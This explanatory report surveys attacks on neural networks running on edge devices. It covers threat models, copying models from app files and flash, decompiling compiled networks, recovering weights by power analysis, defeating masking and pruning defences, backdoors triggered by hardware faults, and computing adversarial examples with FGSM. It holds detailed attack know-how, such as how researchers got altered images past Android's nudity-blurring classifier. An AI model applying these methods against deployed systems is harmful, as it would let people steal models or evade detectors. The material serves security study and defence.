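# How attackers can defeat, deceive or coerce neural networks on edge devices

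## The parts of an embedded neural network and the parts of a threat model

An edge device runs a neural network on its own hardware, near where the data arise, instead of sending the data to a server. Many doorbells, parking monitors, phones, cars and factory sensors now work this way. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The fixed numbers in that chain, called weights, come from training on examples. Inference means running the trained network on a new input to get an output. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives privacy, power, latency and the volume of some data as four reasons for keeping inference local. A hospital may be unwilling to let patient records leave the building, and a self-driving car cannot wait for a reply from a data centre.

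Local inference keeps the inputs private, but it also lets people with physical access inspect the model and disturb it while it runs, as *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) points out. For example, a stranger can unscrew a doorbell and take it home, whereas with a server they can send requests and read the answers.

### One picture through a person-detecting camera

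Cameras that detect people need very little hardware. Espressif, which makes cheap microcontrollers, publishes a *Person detection example* that runs a 250-kilobyte network. A similar demonstration in NXP's *MCUXpresso SDK Documentation* takes 405 milliseconds per picture. Suppose such a camera watches the back door of a warehouse and sounds an alarm when somebody appears.

The picture begins as a scene, which might include a person, their clothes, the light and the wall behind them. Anyone who can walk past can change the scene without tools. Light then passes through the lens onto a sensor chip, which turns it into numbers. An attacker at this stage can cover the lens, shine a bright light into it, or exploit how the chip records light.

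The sensor sends its data over a bus, a few copper tracks on the circuit board. An attacker who opens the case can read that data or supply their own pictures. In *Breaking TinyML*, which tests machine learning on microcontrollers (TinyML), Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) programmed a second microcontroller to imitate the sensor, fed pictures to the target board and read the answers off an output pin.

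Preprocessing software then shrinks the picture to the size the network expects and rescales its brightness. This is ordinary code, and an attacker who edits it changes every picture the network receives. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack of this type on Android apps. The attackers inserted code into the resizing, rotation and colour steps and left the model unchanged.

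The weights are stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The firmware, the software that starts the camera and runs its functions, is usually stored there too. An attacker can copy the model by reading the flash, and alter or replace it by writing to the flash. If the memory is a separate chip, the weights also cross a bus on their way to the processor. *TID-106*, an entry in a threat catalogue from MITRE, an American research non-profit, describes an attacker who taps such a bus to read the data and may also be able to change it if the bus lacks encryption and authentication.

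Inference software fetches the weights and runs the network layer by layer. An attacker who can install firmware can also replace this software. The processor's power draw and radio noise vary with the computation. This leakage is called a side channel, and an attacker can use it to learn about the model without reading any memory. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the processor while it is running so that it computes or reads something wrong.

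The network outputs a score. NXP's demonstration prints the score for a detected person on its debug console ("37 %" in the sample log), along with the position of a box around them. The firmware compares the score with a decision threshold, say 60%, and sounds the alarm if the score is higher. An attacker who can edit the firmware can silence the alarm by setting the threshold above 100%, without changing any weights. The alarm travels over a wire, which an attacker can cut, or by radio, which they can jam. They can also watch for alarms, each of which reveals that a score exceeded the threshold.

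### Weights as small integers

Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Microcontrollers have little memory and are faster with integers, so developers convert the network to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. Huckelberry and colleagues note that several common accelerators, including Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantized networks.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, written for Google's inference software for small devices, gives the rule for turning a stored integer back into a real value: subtract the zero point and multiply by the scale. Turned round, the rule gives the integer to store:

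q = round(r / S) + Z

Here r is the real value, S is the scale (the size of one step) and Z is the zero point (the integer that stands for zero). For example, an activation (an intermediate result that one layer passes to the next) might have r = 1.37, S = 0.05 and Z = −20. Dividing 1.37 by 0.05 gives 27.4, which rounds to 27. Adding −20 gives 7, which the device stores. Converting back gives (7 + 20) × 0.05 = 1.35, a rounding error of 0.02. The error is at most half a step, or 0.025, for values between −5.4 and 7.35, the range that the integers −128 to 127 can represent in this case. The device stores values outside that range as −128 or 127, whichever is nearer. For weights, Google fixes Z at 0 and uses only the integers −127 to 127.

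A stored weight therefore fills exactly one byte, and a small physical change can have a large numerical effect. If the top bit of a byte holding 63 flips, the weight becomes −65. Rounding also makes the network's output change in steps instead of smoothly, so a slight change of input often has no effect. This makes deceptive inputs harder to calculate with the usual methods, but Huckelberry and colleagues argue that some of the apparent robustness arises because earlier researchers tested quantized networks with unsuitable attacks.

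### Goal, capability and knowledge

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Like any system, the warehouse camera can only be judged secure or insecure against a threat model. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The capabilities it lists include control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to submit queries and receive predictions.

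Huckelberry and colleagues describe a threat model for hardware much like the camera. Their attackers want the network to misclassify slightly altered pictures. They have physical access to the device for long enough to feed it pictures, but perhaps not long enough to extract the firmware. They can watch an output pin, the power draw or the timing of Wi-Fi packets. They know that the network uses 8-bit integers and have pictures similar to the training data, but they don't have the architecture or the weights.

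A threat model's exclusions matter as much as the attacks it covers. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) considers one adversary who wants to copy the model and can dump any unprotected data in flash, and another who wants a remote party to accept a forged result. It excludes side channels, fault injection, invasive hardware changes and denial of service. A camera built to that design could therefore satisfy every guarantee and still fail against an attacker with fault-injection equipment.

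An attacker can have one of three levels of knowledge about the model. With white-box access, they know the whole model, as someone would after copying and decoding the camera's flash. With grey-box access, they know part of it or can see its confidence scores, as anyone connected to the console could if the manufacturer shipped the product with NXP's debug messages still switched on. With black-box access, they see only its final answers, like a person across the street who can tell only whether the alarm went off. Knowledge of the hardware, firmware and training data also matters, because each makes different attacks possible.

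Researchers disagree on where black-box attacks end and grey-box attacks begin. NIST classifies attacks that use confidence scores as black-box and reserves "gray-box" for cases such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Huckelberry and colleagues call score-based attacks grey-box. A "black-box" success rate in one paper may therefore depend on information that a black-box attacker in another paper does not have.

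### Defeat, deceive, coerce

This report uses three working terms to distinguish attacks that goals such as "integrity violation" group together. For example, a burglar whose shirt fools the network and a technician who has rewritten the device's flash memory both violate integrity.

An attacker defeats the camera by keeping it from doing its job. A burglar shines a strong lamp into the lens, the pictures turn white, and the network finds nobody in them. An attacker deceives the camera by arranging its input so that it reports something false, without altering the device. The burglar might wear a printed pattern that lowers the person score below the threshold. Huckelberry and colleagues give the examples of patterned clothing and a sticker on a number plate that hides a car from a parking monitor. An attacker coerces the camera by changing the model or the computation to dictate the result.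 Someone with access to the flash could install weights that yield "no person" for every picture.

In each case, the guard at the monitor sees no alarm, but the attacks differ in the evidence they leave on the camera. Deception leaves the firmware and weights exactly as the manufacturer shipped them, so checking them finds nothing. An attacker who coerces the result by rewriting the weights leaves a change that can be found, while one who causes a momentary fault in the processor may leave no trace in storage.

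The terms overlap in places. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker. Suppose someone has trained a camera's network to ignore any person carrying a yellow umbrella. Training the network this way coerces the camera, and walking past with the umbrella deceives it. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* uses a hardware fault as the trigger instead of an object like the umbrella. A precisely characterised disturbance changes the network's intermediate data in a reproducible way, which sets off the hidden behaviour. This attacker coerces the device twice, first by planting the backdoor and then by injecting the fault, without altering the scene.

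An attacker who injects images over the data bus is another borderline case. This counts as deception because the model and its arithmetic are intact, even though the attacker must open the device's casing.

### Three schemes for sorting attacks

In 2019, Isakov and colleagues proposed an early classification of attacks on neural networks on edge devices, based on both the attacker's aim and level of access. It has five levels of access and four aims: denial of service, violation of user privacy (taking recordings or other personal data), violation of model privacy (taking the network or learning about its training data) and violation of integrity (making the network give wrong results). It also includes wider versions of the user-privacy and integrity aims for attacks that spread beyond one device. For example, an attacker who controls one device in a group that trains a shared model may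 plant a backdoor in all of them.

| Level of access | What the attacker reaches | An attack that Isakov and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | The sensor, interface or network | Training an imitation of the model from its answers |
| Software side channel | Also the timing or amount of the device's normal output | Working out the architecture from the running time |
| Physical side channel | Power draw or emissions, measured close by | Recovering an input picture from power measurements |
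| Board probing | Exposed wires and memory chips | Recording the model as it crosses the memory bus |
| Opening the chip | Circuits inside the chip package | Flipping bits with a laser to change the result |

Attacks lower in the table generally take more effort. Opening a chip requires a specialised laboratory and often destroys the device, while attacks in the higher rows can require no contact at all. More effort does not necessarily mean more harm. The burglar's printed shirt belongs in the top row because it works through the sensor, but for a warehouse that loses its stock, it is as harmful as any laser attack.

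The scheme is dated in two ways. It covers only attacks completed after deployment, which excludes most backdoors. Isakov and colleagues also held that denial-of-service attacks on the network itself work only where the amount of computation depends on the input, because an ordinary feed-forward network does the same work for every picture. Huang and colleagues cite a later attack that gets around this by poisoning the training data so that fewer intermediate values are zero, which raises energy use and delay on processors that skip zeros to save work. On processors without that feature the attack may do nothing, though an attacker could still blind the camera with a lamp.

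MITRE maintains EMB3D for makers, owners and testers of embedded devices. *The EMB3D™ Threat Model for Embedded Devices* (Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues, 2024) uses "threat model" differently from the sense above, to mean the set of threats relevant to a particular device. The user starts by listing the device's properties, then looks up the threats that go with each property, and then the mitigations. For the warehouse camera, EMB3D links the property "includes a microprocessor" to power analysis and fault injection, and peripheral data buses to interception. It also grades each threat's maturity, from purely theoretical to observed in real use, which helps an assessor separate laboratory results from common practice.

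MITRE's *EMB3D™ Threats Enumeration* lists 81 threats, but none of them mentions a neural network or a manipulated scene. MITRE's *Version History* dates the latest release to June 2026, but the threat entries have not changed since April 2025. An assessor who relied on EMB3D alone would examine a camera's flash, buses and update mechanism thoroughly but never consider a shirt printed with a pattern that fools the model. EMB3D also lists single techniques and does not model sequences. If an attacker copied the model from flash, used the copy to compute the pattern and printed it on a shirt, only the copying would appear in the list.

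Huang and colleagues, writing in July 2026 about phones, sort attackers by the point at which they interfere. An input-level adversary controls the data that go into the model, a model-level adversary gets at the stored model file, and an execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the model while it runs. This scheme matches the distinction between deceiving and coercing more closely than EMB3D does. They consider model-level attacks more practical than input-level ones, because every user receives a copy of the model, whereas a phone's owner normally decides what to photograph.

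That ranking does not apply to the warehouse. Anyone on the pavement in front of a fixed camera controls part of its input, but reaching its flash memory may take a ladder and some time alone.

### What differs from a server

The most obvious difference between an edge device and a server is that attackers can get physical access to the device. A server's operator sees every query and can look for signs of an attack. Isakov and colleagues describe PRADA, a detector that recognised attempts to copy a model by the pattern of successive queries, although attackers can hide by mixing in harmless ones. If attackers steal a camera, they can query its network without being monitored. Huckelberry and colleagues used 50,000 queries to build their imitation of a target network, which would take less than six hours at the 405 milliseconds per picture of NXP's demonstration.

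Identical copies of a device help the attacker further, because the attacker does not need the victim's camera until the final attack. Hahn and colleagues assume that attackers own examples of the device, on which they can do their research and prepare an attack. This assumption is common. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), the attacker wants to learn whether a given sample was in the training data, and practises on a second device with the same hardware before measuring the target. Copies also make destructive methods affordable, since the attacker can replace a ruined device by buying another. If the whole product line carries the same weights, a pattern that works against one camera may work against all of them.

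Many embedded systems are difficult or impossible to update, according to Huckelberry and colleagues. EMB3D lists lack of update support as a device property and pairs it with the threat "Device Vulnerabilities Unpatchable". A server operator can replace a compromised model for all users with a single update, but a camera manufacturer may have to leave the old model in use until customers throw their cameras away.

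The hardware also has little capacity for defences. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found TinyML systems lack the computing power for robust measures such as TLS, the standard internet encryption protocol, and masking, which hides the link between a computation and its power draw. Secure boot, which checks the firmware at start-up, remains feasible. Isakov and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption, which would let the device compute on data without decrypting them, can slow inference by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

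Local inference has advantages for the defender. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that it exposes less to attackers on the network, and Isakov and colleagues expect software side channels to matter less on a device that serves one user than on a shared server. But research on protection has concentrated on theft. In the 71 publications that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about half of the defences address theft of the model or other intellectual property, while only a quarter of the attack papers do. Roughly a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, in which an altered input makes the network give a wrong answer, but the reviewers found no papers on defending against them. General defences exist, such as training a network on altered inputs with their correct labels, but NIST notes that this lowers accuracy, and a 250-kilobyte network may have little accuracy to spare.

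## What attackers learn from hardware, firmware, the model and its training data

An attacker may know something about an edge device's hardware, its firmware, its model and the data on which the manufacturer trained that model.

| What the attacker knows | How they might learn it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the board, processor, memory and accelerator | Chip markings, datasheets, opening a device they have bought | Buying an identical board and rehearsing on it |
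| Firmware: the code around the network | Reading the flash memory, downloading an update | Reproducing the preprocessing, reading the decision threshold, finding weak checks on updates |
| Model: the architecture and the weights | Copying the file, analysing compiled code, measuring power or radio noise | Computing gradients, which show how to alter an input |
| Training data: the examples themselves, or their general type | Public datasets, documentation, guesses from the device's task | Training a surrogate (an imitation of the model) and finding situations the model has rarely seen |

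Hardware is usually the easiest to learn about. Anyone who buys the same type of camera as the one at the warehouse can open it, read the markings on the chips and download the datasheets. They can also load networks of their choosing onto that camera and learn what each one looks like in a power measurement.

Firmware matters to attackers because an altered picture has to survive its preprocessing. A pattern designed for the whole frame may fail if the firmware crops the edges first. From the threshold, the attacker learns how much to lower the detector's score. If the alarm sounds at 60%, a burglar only needs to bring the person score from 90% down to 59%. The update code shows whether the camera checks a signature before installing new software. If it doesn't, the attacker may be able to install a different model instead of designing a pattern. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security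 company, started with the firmware of the Wyze Cam, a consumer camera with an onboard person detector. They explored its programs and vulnerabilities, then attacked the detector.

An attacker who has the model can compute its gradients. The gradient of the person score lists, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 pixels. If a barely visible change to each one lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the effects add up, changing them all lowers it by about 92 percentage points. Without the model, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from a surrogate or from many queries.

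Training data help the burglar build the surrogate. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) notes that attacks prepared on one model remain highly effective against a similar one. It also distinguishes copying a model for accuracy, so that the copy does the task well, from copying it for fidelity, so that the copy gives the same answers as the original. A burglar wants fidelity, because a surrogate that shares the camera's mistakes is more useful than one that detects people better. The data can also suggest attacks that need no computation. If the training pictures show mostly upright adults in daylight, the camera may miss someone crawling under a dark blanket, and the burglar can test this on a camera of their own.

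### A model copied from a phone's files

The simplest way to get a model is to find its file. An ordinary program reaches the device as machine code, but a neural network usually arrives as a data file that a separate inference engine reads. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, point out that developers rely on a few such engines, most of them open source, each with a recognizable file format. All three work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are easy to steal. But they published their attack code and the exact software versions, so others can check the result.

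They targeted SafetyCore, a service Google introduced on Android in November 2024. It runs a neural network on the phone so that Google Messages can blur pictures that may contain nudity.

The researchers searched the files that the service had downloaded and found an unencrypted one with the format marker of Google's TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT). TensorFlow Lite files are made for inference and do not support calculating gradients, so the team used a published tool to convert the model to PyTorch, which does. The tool also converted the quantized weights back to approximate real values using the scale and zero point, which the file contains because the phone needs them for inference. The original rounding error remains, but the team saw no significant difference between the copy and the quantized model, so quantization did not protect the weights from someone who had the file.

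They still had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model took a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returned four scores. Explicit pictures raised some scores above 0.5, while harmless pictures kept all four below it, which was enough for them to choose a target for the attack. They then used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction given by the gradient while keeping it within a fixed distance of its original value.

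Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android device, where Messages blurred all three. They state that the same method lets explicit pictures through, but for ethical reasons they did not demonstrate this. The attack code was fewer than 30 lines long.

Three pictures show that the attack can work but are too few to establish a success rate. The team also resized the pictures to exactly what the network expects and saved them without lossy compression, because JPEG would have removed part of the alteration. A burglar in front of a camera can't control individual pixels in this way. All Android phones with SafetyCore share the same model, but if Google replaced it, the altered pictures might stop working.

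The team also tried model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct typical examples of its training data. This failed even though they had full knowledge of the model. They think the training pictures were too varied and the categories overlapped too much.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Manufacturers can encrypt the model file in storage, which adds little delay on a phone. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that decrypting a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 took 0.02 seconds.

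Ordinary inference software cannot multiply encrypted weights, so the device has to decrypt them before it runs the model, which leaves a readable copy in working memory. An attacker with full control of the operating system can intercept the model as the program passes it to the inference engine. Guyomard and colleagues explain that the engine's source code is usually public, which makes the loading function easy to find. Nayan and colleagues describe an earlier tool that took models from memory even though the developers had applied three layers of encryption. The key can also be a weakness, because earlier researchers found keys inside the same app package as the model they were supposed to protect.

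Encryption still makes attacks harder. An attacker who reads the flash chip of an encrypted camera gets unusable data, so they must instead run code on the camera, attach a debugger or probe its working memory. Nayan and colleagues consider even traditional encryption highly effective against attackers who collect models in bulk.

A trusted execution environment goes further by providing a protected area of the processor that can hold the decrypted weights in memory the main operating system cannot read. But according to Nayan and colleagues, such areas are usually small and slow, and if developers split a large network between the protected area and the rest of the chip, the data passing between them can reveal information about the model. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) add in *ASGARD* that some existing phone designs keep the whole network inside the protected area but can then use only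 the main processor, not the accelerator.

### How often extraction works in practice

Nayan and colleagues also measured how many developers protect their models. They collected about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards and searched them with an existing tool, which found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The tool could extract 33.83% of the distinct models without meeting any protection. Counting every copy, it could extract 48.81%, so models that appear in many apps are less often protected than rare ones. These common models are also the most rewarding to steal, and an earlier study that they cite found a single model in more than 80 apps. The tool's success rate continued to rise over the four years, even though more defences became available.

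These figures are for apps anyone can download. Microcontroller firmware may be harder to get, so the proportion could be quite different for cameras and sensors.

Nayan and colleagues had much less success with the more elaborate attacks. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each published project working, then tried representative tools on real models.

| Approach | What they tried | Outcome |
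|---|---|---|
| Copying decrypted models from memory | 10 encrypted models, chosen from the 27 in suitable formats | No complete, usable model |
| Watching memory and bus activity | A tool that infers the architecture | Repeated the published results but failed on real models |
| Flipping bits in memory to infer weights | Models in PyTorch format | Could not run, because the tool supported only four outdated architectures |
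| Training an imitation from queries | 8 PyTorch models | None would load, though the tool reached 92–94% accuracy in its original test |

The reasons were often mundane. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country before they would run the model, and banking apps required a local bank account. Log files were incompatible, and old code no longer ran on current hardware. We can infer little from these problems about whether the devices leak. A team that wants the model from a particular camera can write its own tool and spend more than a week on it. But an assessor who reads that an attack recovers models with high accuracy should not assume that it would work on the product they are assessing.

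Attackers who have a complete copy of a model may still have to find out what its inputs and outputs mean before they can use it. Guyomard and colleagues did this for SafetyCore's model by feeding it sample pictures.

### Networks compiled into code

Some devices have no recognizable model file. The manufacturer's software may turn each operation of the network, such as a convolution or an addition, into its own piece of machine code, or it may store the network in a proprietary format that only the manufacturer's inference engine can read. Decompilers translate machine code back into something more readable. Earlier ones recognized the code patterns of particular compilers, so they could fail on code from a new compiler.

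*NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) identifies each network operation from its inputs and outputs, because a convolution does the same mathematics whichever compiler produced its code. The system first looks for functions that might be network operations, for example because they contain nested loops. It then pauses the running device at these functions and records the blocks of memory they read and write. A classifier trained on 960,000 artificial examples identifies the operation, and further networks estimate its settings, such as the size of a convolution's filter. The system rebuilds the whole architecture by connecting two operations when one reads a block that the other has written.

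Wu and colleagues tested it on boards from NXP and Texas Instruments with four networks whose architecture they knew. They attempted 100 recoveries for each of six combinations of board and network, using ten recordings per recovery. For each combination, between 92 and 100 recoveries were identical to the original. All the errors came from confusing average pooling with maximum pooling, which shrink the data by taking the average or the maximum of neighbouring values.

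They then examined a closed-source image classifier that came with another NXP board. The architecture they recovered matched MobileNet v2, a well-known public design, although they could not check this against the original. Knowing the architecture gave them a better surrogate. They took a public MobileNet v2, adjusted it using 1,000 pictures and the target's scores for them, and used it to calculate altered pictures. For comparison, they did the same with ResNet-50, another public network, as an attacker who did not know the architecture might do.

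The target classified 74.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly. With the smallest alterations, its accuracy fell to 61.2% when the surrogate had the right architecture and 63.8% when it did not. With alterations ten times as large, accuracy was 37.6% and 49.9% respectively, and with the largest it was 23.0% and 35.6%. Knowing the architecture therefore helped very little when the alterations had to be small and considerably more when they could be large, though the test covered only one target and one alternative architecture. Wu and colleagues call the comparison attack black-box, but it also used the target's scores, so an attacker who sees only final answers would probably do worse.

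NeuroScope needs debugging access, either through the operating system or through a hardware debugger attached to the board. It cannot monitor computation inside an accelerator, so the attacker must make the device run the network on its main processor instead. Some inference software, including Nvidia's TensorRT on its Jetson boards, does not allow this. NeuroScope also does not recover weights, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a decompiler that does recover them and uses a large language model to identify the operation each piece of code performs.

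Manufacturers can remove debugging ports or obfuscate the code, rewriting it to be harder to follow without changing what it does. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) obfuscates the arithmetic in compiled networks. Wu and colleagues expect obfuscation to make the operations and the memory they use harder to find. They don't expect it to hide what an operation does once the attacker has found it, because its inputs and outputs stay the same.

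### How power and radio noise reveal a network

An attacker who cannot read the memory or attach a debugger may still be able to measure the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions while it works. A recording of either over time is called a trace.

The shape of a trace reveals the architecture. A convolution repeats a similar calculation on successive patches of the picture, which produces a regular wave. Larger layers take longer, and the pattern changes from one layer to the next. Joud and colleagues call reading these patterns by eye, from one or a few traces, simple power analysis.

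Weights take more work to recover, because a single multiplication makes only a tiny difference to the measurements. The usual method works because a processor's power draw rises slightly with the number of ones in the binary numbers it handles. Suppose the attacker knows that a weight is either 5 or 11. If a pixel's value is 3 in one picture, the product is 15 (binary 1111, with four ones) or 33 (100001, with two). If its value is 7 in a second picture, the product is 35 (100011, with three) or 77 (1001101, with four). From the first picture to the second, the power should fall slightly if the weight is 5 and rise if it is 11.

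In practice the attacker has up to 256 candidates for an 8-bit weight and a lot of noise. They record thousands of inferences on random pictures and, for each candidate, calculate

h = a + w × x

Here x is the pixel value, w is the candidate weight and a is the running total from the weights already recovered. The attackers count the 1 bits in h for every picture and calculate how closely the counts correlate with the measured power. The candidate with the strongest correlation is probably the right one. They add it to the running total and go on to the next weight. This is correlation power analysis, which researchers first used to steal encryption keys.

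The first weight is harder to identify because there is no running total yet. Doubling a number only shifts its binary digits to the left, so a weight of 10 always gives the same number of ones as a weight of 5. The attacker has to tell such candidates apart in some other way.

Someone who can only send queries never sees these intermediate results. Potluri and Koushanfar, in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, therefore consider hardware attacks many orders of magnitude more powerful than queries alone. They also find that 64% of published attacks and defences concern chips that do one calculation at a time, although commercial accelerators do many at once. An accelerator mixes each weight's contribution with those of many others, which makes the weights harder to recover. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, still recovered weights from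 graphics processors in edge devices by concentrating on partial sums.

### Rebuilding a network on Google's Edge TPU

Google does not publish the internal design of the Edge TPU, its accelerator for small devices. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues at North Carolina State University recovered the architectures of networks running on it by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions (*TPUXtract*, 2025).

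Researchers considered 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer, covering its type and settings such as filter size and number of filters. A layer's trace also depends on the layers before it, because they determine how much data it receives. Two layers together therefore have about 30 million possible configurations, and a catalogue covering a whole network would be impossibly large.

The team avoided this by working through the network one layer at a time:

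1. They recorded the unknown network during an inference.
2. They built small networks for all the possible first layers, ran them on the same kind of chip and recorded each one.
3. They slid each recording along the unknown trace and looked for the best correlation, which gave both the layer's configuration and the point where it began.
4. They fixed that first layer, built a new set of networks with every possible second layer, and repeated the process until they reached the end of the trace.

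Each step needs only about 5,500 comparisons, however deep the network is. The team tested the method on 18 networks for tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. It recovered 14 of them without error and averaged 99.91% accuracy. Its mistakes were small. In one network, for example, it reported 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

The 99.91% figure applies only to the architecture, and Kurian and colleagues list the failure to recover weights as a limitation. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, misleadingly describes the result as a copy of the model with 99.91% accuracy. A network with the right layers and the wrong weights gives useless answers, so an attacker would still have to train it or obtain the weights by another method.

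The percentage also assumes that the attacker correctly guesses which layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The trace shows that this happens but not which earlier layer supplied the second input. For layers that add their inputs, the team could find out by setting weights in the unknown network to zero, but an outsider would need a further attack to do this. The method did not work for layers that place their inputs side by side. A wrong guess did not prevent the recovery of later layers, but the resulting architecture would be wrong at that point.

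The team used laboratory equipment. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, scanned the chip with a sensitive probe on a motorized table, and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope. A separate device recognized patterns in the signal and started the recording at the right moment. The team also programmed a pin on the board to signal the start of each inference, which may not be possible on a finished product.

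The attacker must also know which inference software the device uses and be able to feed it pictures, but doesn't need to see its answers. The attack takes about three hours per layer, so the smallest network tested, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242, about a month. Most of that time is spent recording known networks. According to NC State, the attacker can do this on a second device of the same specification, so they may need the victim's device only briefly. But Kurian and colleagues describe running the known and unknown networks on the same set-up, and differences between two boards could make the match less accurate. The team reported the vulnerability to Google.

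Attackers can also use emissions from the same chip to recover its inputs. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present such an attack on the Edge TPU in *Leaking at the Edge*. For a device that processes faces or medical images, this leak may matter more than theft of the model.

An attacker inside the supply chain could obtain weights without any measuring equipment. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) added a small hidden circuit to a Wi-Fi transmitter. The circuit reads the weights from memory and adds one byte to each transmission by slightly changing its opening signal. A nearby receiver collects the bytes. A 250-kilobyte network would leak in about 250,000 transmissions, and the largest model they tested took less than two hours over a fast, stable connection. The circuit raised the share of the chip's logic in use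 from 31% to 32%. Only the chip's designer or manufacturer, or someone working with them, could insert it. The attacker must also already know the architecture, which Kurian and colleagues recovered. The test was simplified, with weights supplied from outside instead of from a working accelerator.

### Masking, shuffling and approximation

Designers can try to remove the link between the trace and the weights by masking values with random numbers. Instead of handling the value 15, the device might handle 200 and 71, which add up to 15 if it discards multiples of 256. It picks a new random pair for every inference, so an attacker can't learn anything about the 15 from the power draw of either number alone. Masking can come with a mathematical proof of security, but Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Strike* that its overhead grows quadratically. If a designer doubles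 the number of random parts to resist a stronger attacker, the work roughly quadruples.

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications, or of whole neurons, in every inference without changing the values. The attacker then no longer knows which weight belongs to which moment in the trace. The device has to generate and keep track of a new random order each time. Casalino and colleagues list shuffling among the defences that increase running time, energy use or on-chip resource use. For the Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues suggest related measures, such as dummy operations between layers and unrelated calculations during inference, but did not test them.

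A battery-powered sensor may not be able to support such overhead, which is why approximation looked attractive. In 2025, Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, which divides an image's pixels into important and unimportant ones according to how much they affect accuracy. The device always processes the important pixels and randomly skips some of the others. The trace then shifts in time from one inference to the next, and the attacker doesn't know which weights contributed to the running total. In theory, the number of traces needed to recover the weights rises exponentially.

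Casalino and colleagues defeated this defence in January 2026. The program has to check whether each pixel is important and then whether to skip it. Important pixels, unimportant pixels that it processes and unimportant pixels that it skips each leave a pattern of a different length and shape in the trace. The attackers used these patterns to label every step. They then cut out the sections for the important pixels, joined them together to realign the traces, and applied ordinary correlation power analysis.

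They tested this on a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, running a small network whose first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They targeted seven weights in each neuron and used sets of 50,000 traces.

| Condition | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| No protection | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning, ordinary analysis | 3 of the 25 important weights |
| MACPruning, traces sorted first | 24 of the 25 important weights |

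The defence worked against the ordinary analysis but failed almost completely once the attackers sorted the traces. They recovered even the ten unimportant weights among their targets. Casalino and colleagues suspect that the processor was still leaking information about one weight while it worked on the next, so traces of important weights also contained information about their neighbours.

Rewriting the program to remove the revealing checks would not solve the problem. As long as skipping a pixel looks different from processing it, the attacker can compare many inferences and note which pixels the device never skips. If the device skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that it processes a given unimportant pixel in 20 inferences in a row is about one in a million. Casalino and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to treating important and unimportant pixels differently.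 They described this second attack but did not carry it out.

Their experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers knew the architecture and the program, and they attacked each weight assuming they had recovered all the earlier ones correctly. In a real attack, one early mistake could cause errors in the later weights. The network was also far smaller than a person detector, and they had to write their own version of the defence because Ding and colleagues had not released the code. These limitations don't explain the jump from 3 recovered weights to 24, since both figures come from the same traces and assumptions.

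## Computing inputs that a quantized model misclassifies

An attacker who has copied a camera's model, or trained an imitation of it, can compute an adversarial example, a slightly altered picture that the model misclassifies.

### From the gradient to an altered picture

The calculation uses the loss, a number that is small when the network gives picture x its correct label and large when it gives a wrong one. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large, changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε (epsilon). If the changes δ are small, the loss responds almost in proportion to them:

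L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ is the gradient for the first pixel, g₂ for the second, and so on. Each pixel has its own term, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Where the gradient is positive, they brighten the pixel by ε, and where it is negative, they darken it by ε. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

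x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Suppose a person detector has only three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It calculates the score

s = 1.0·x₁ − 2.0·x₂ + 1.5·x₃ − 0.5

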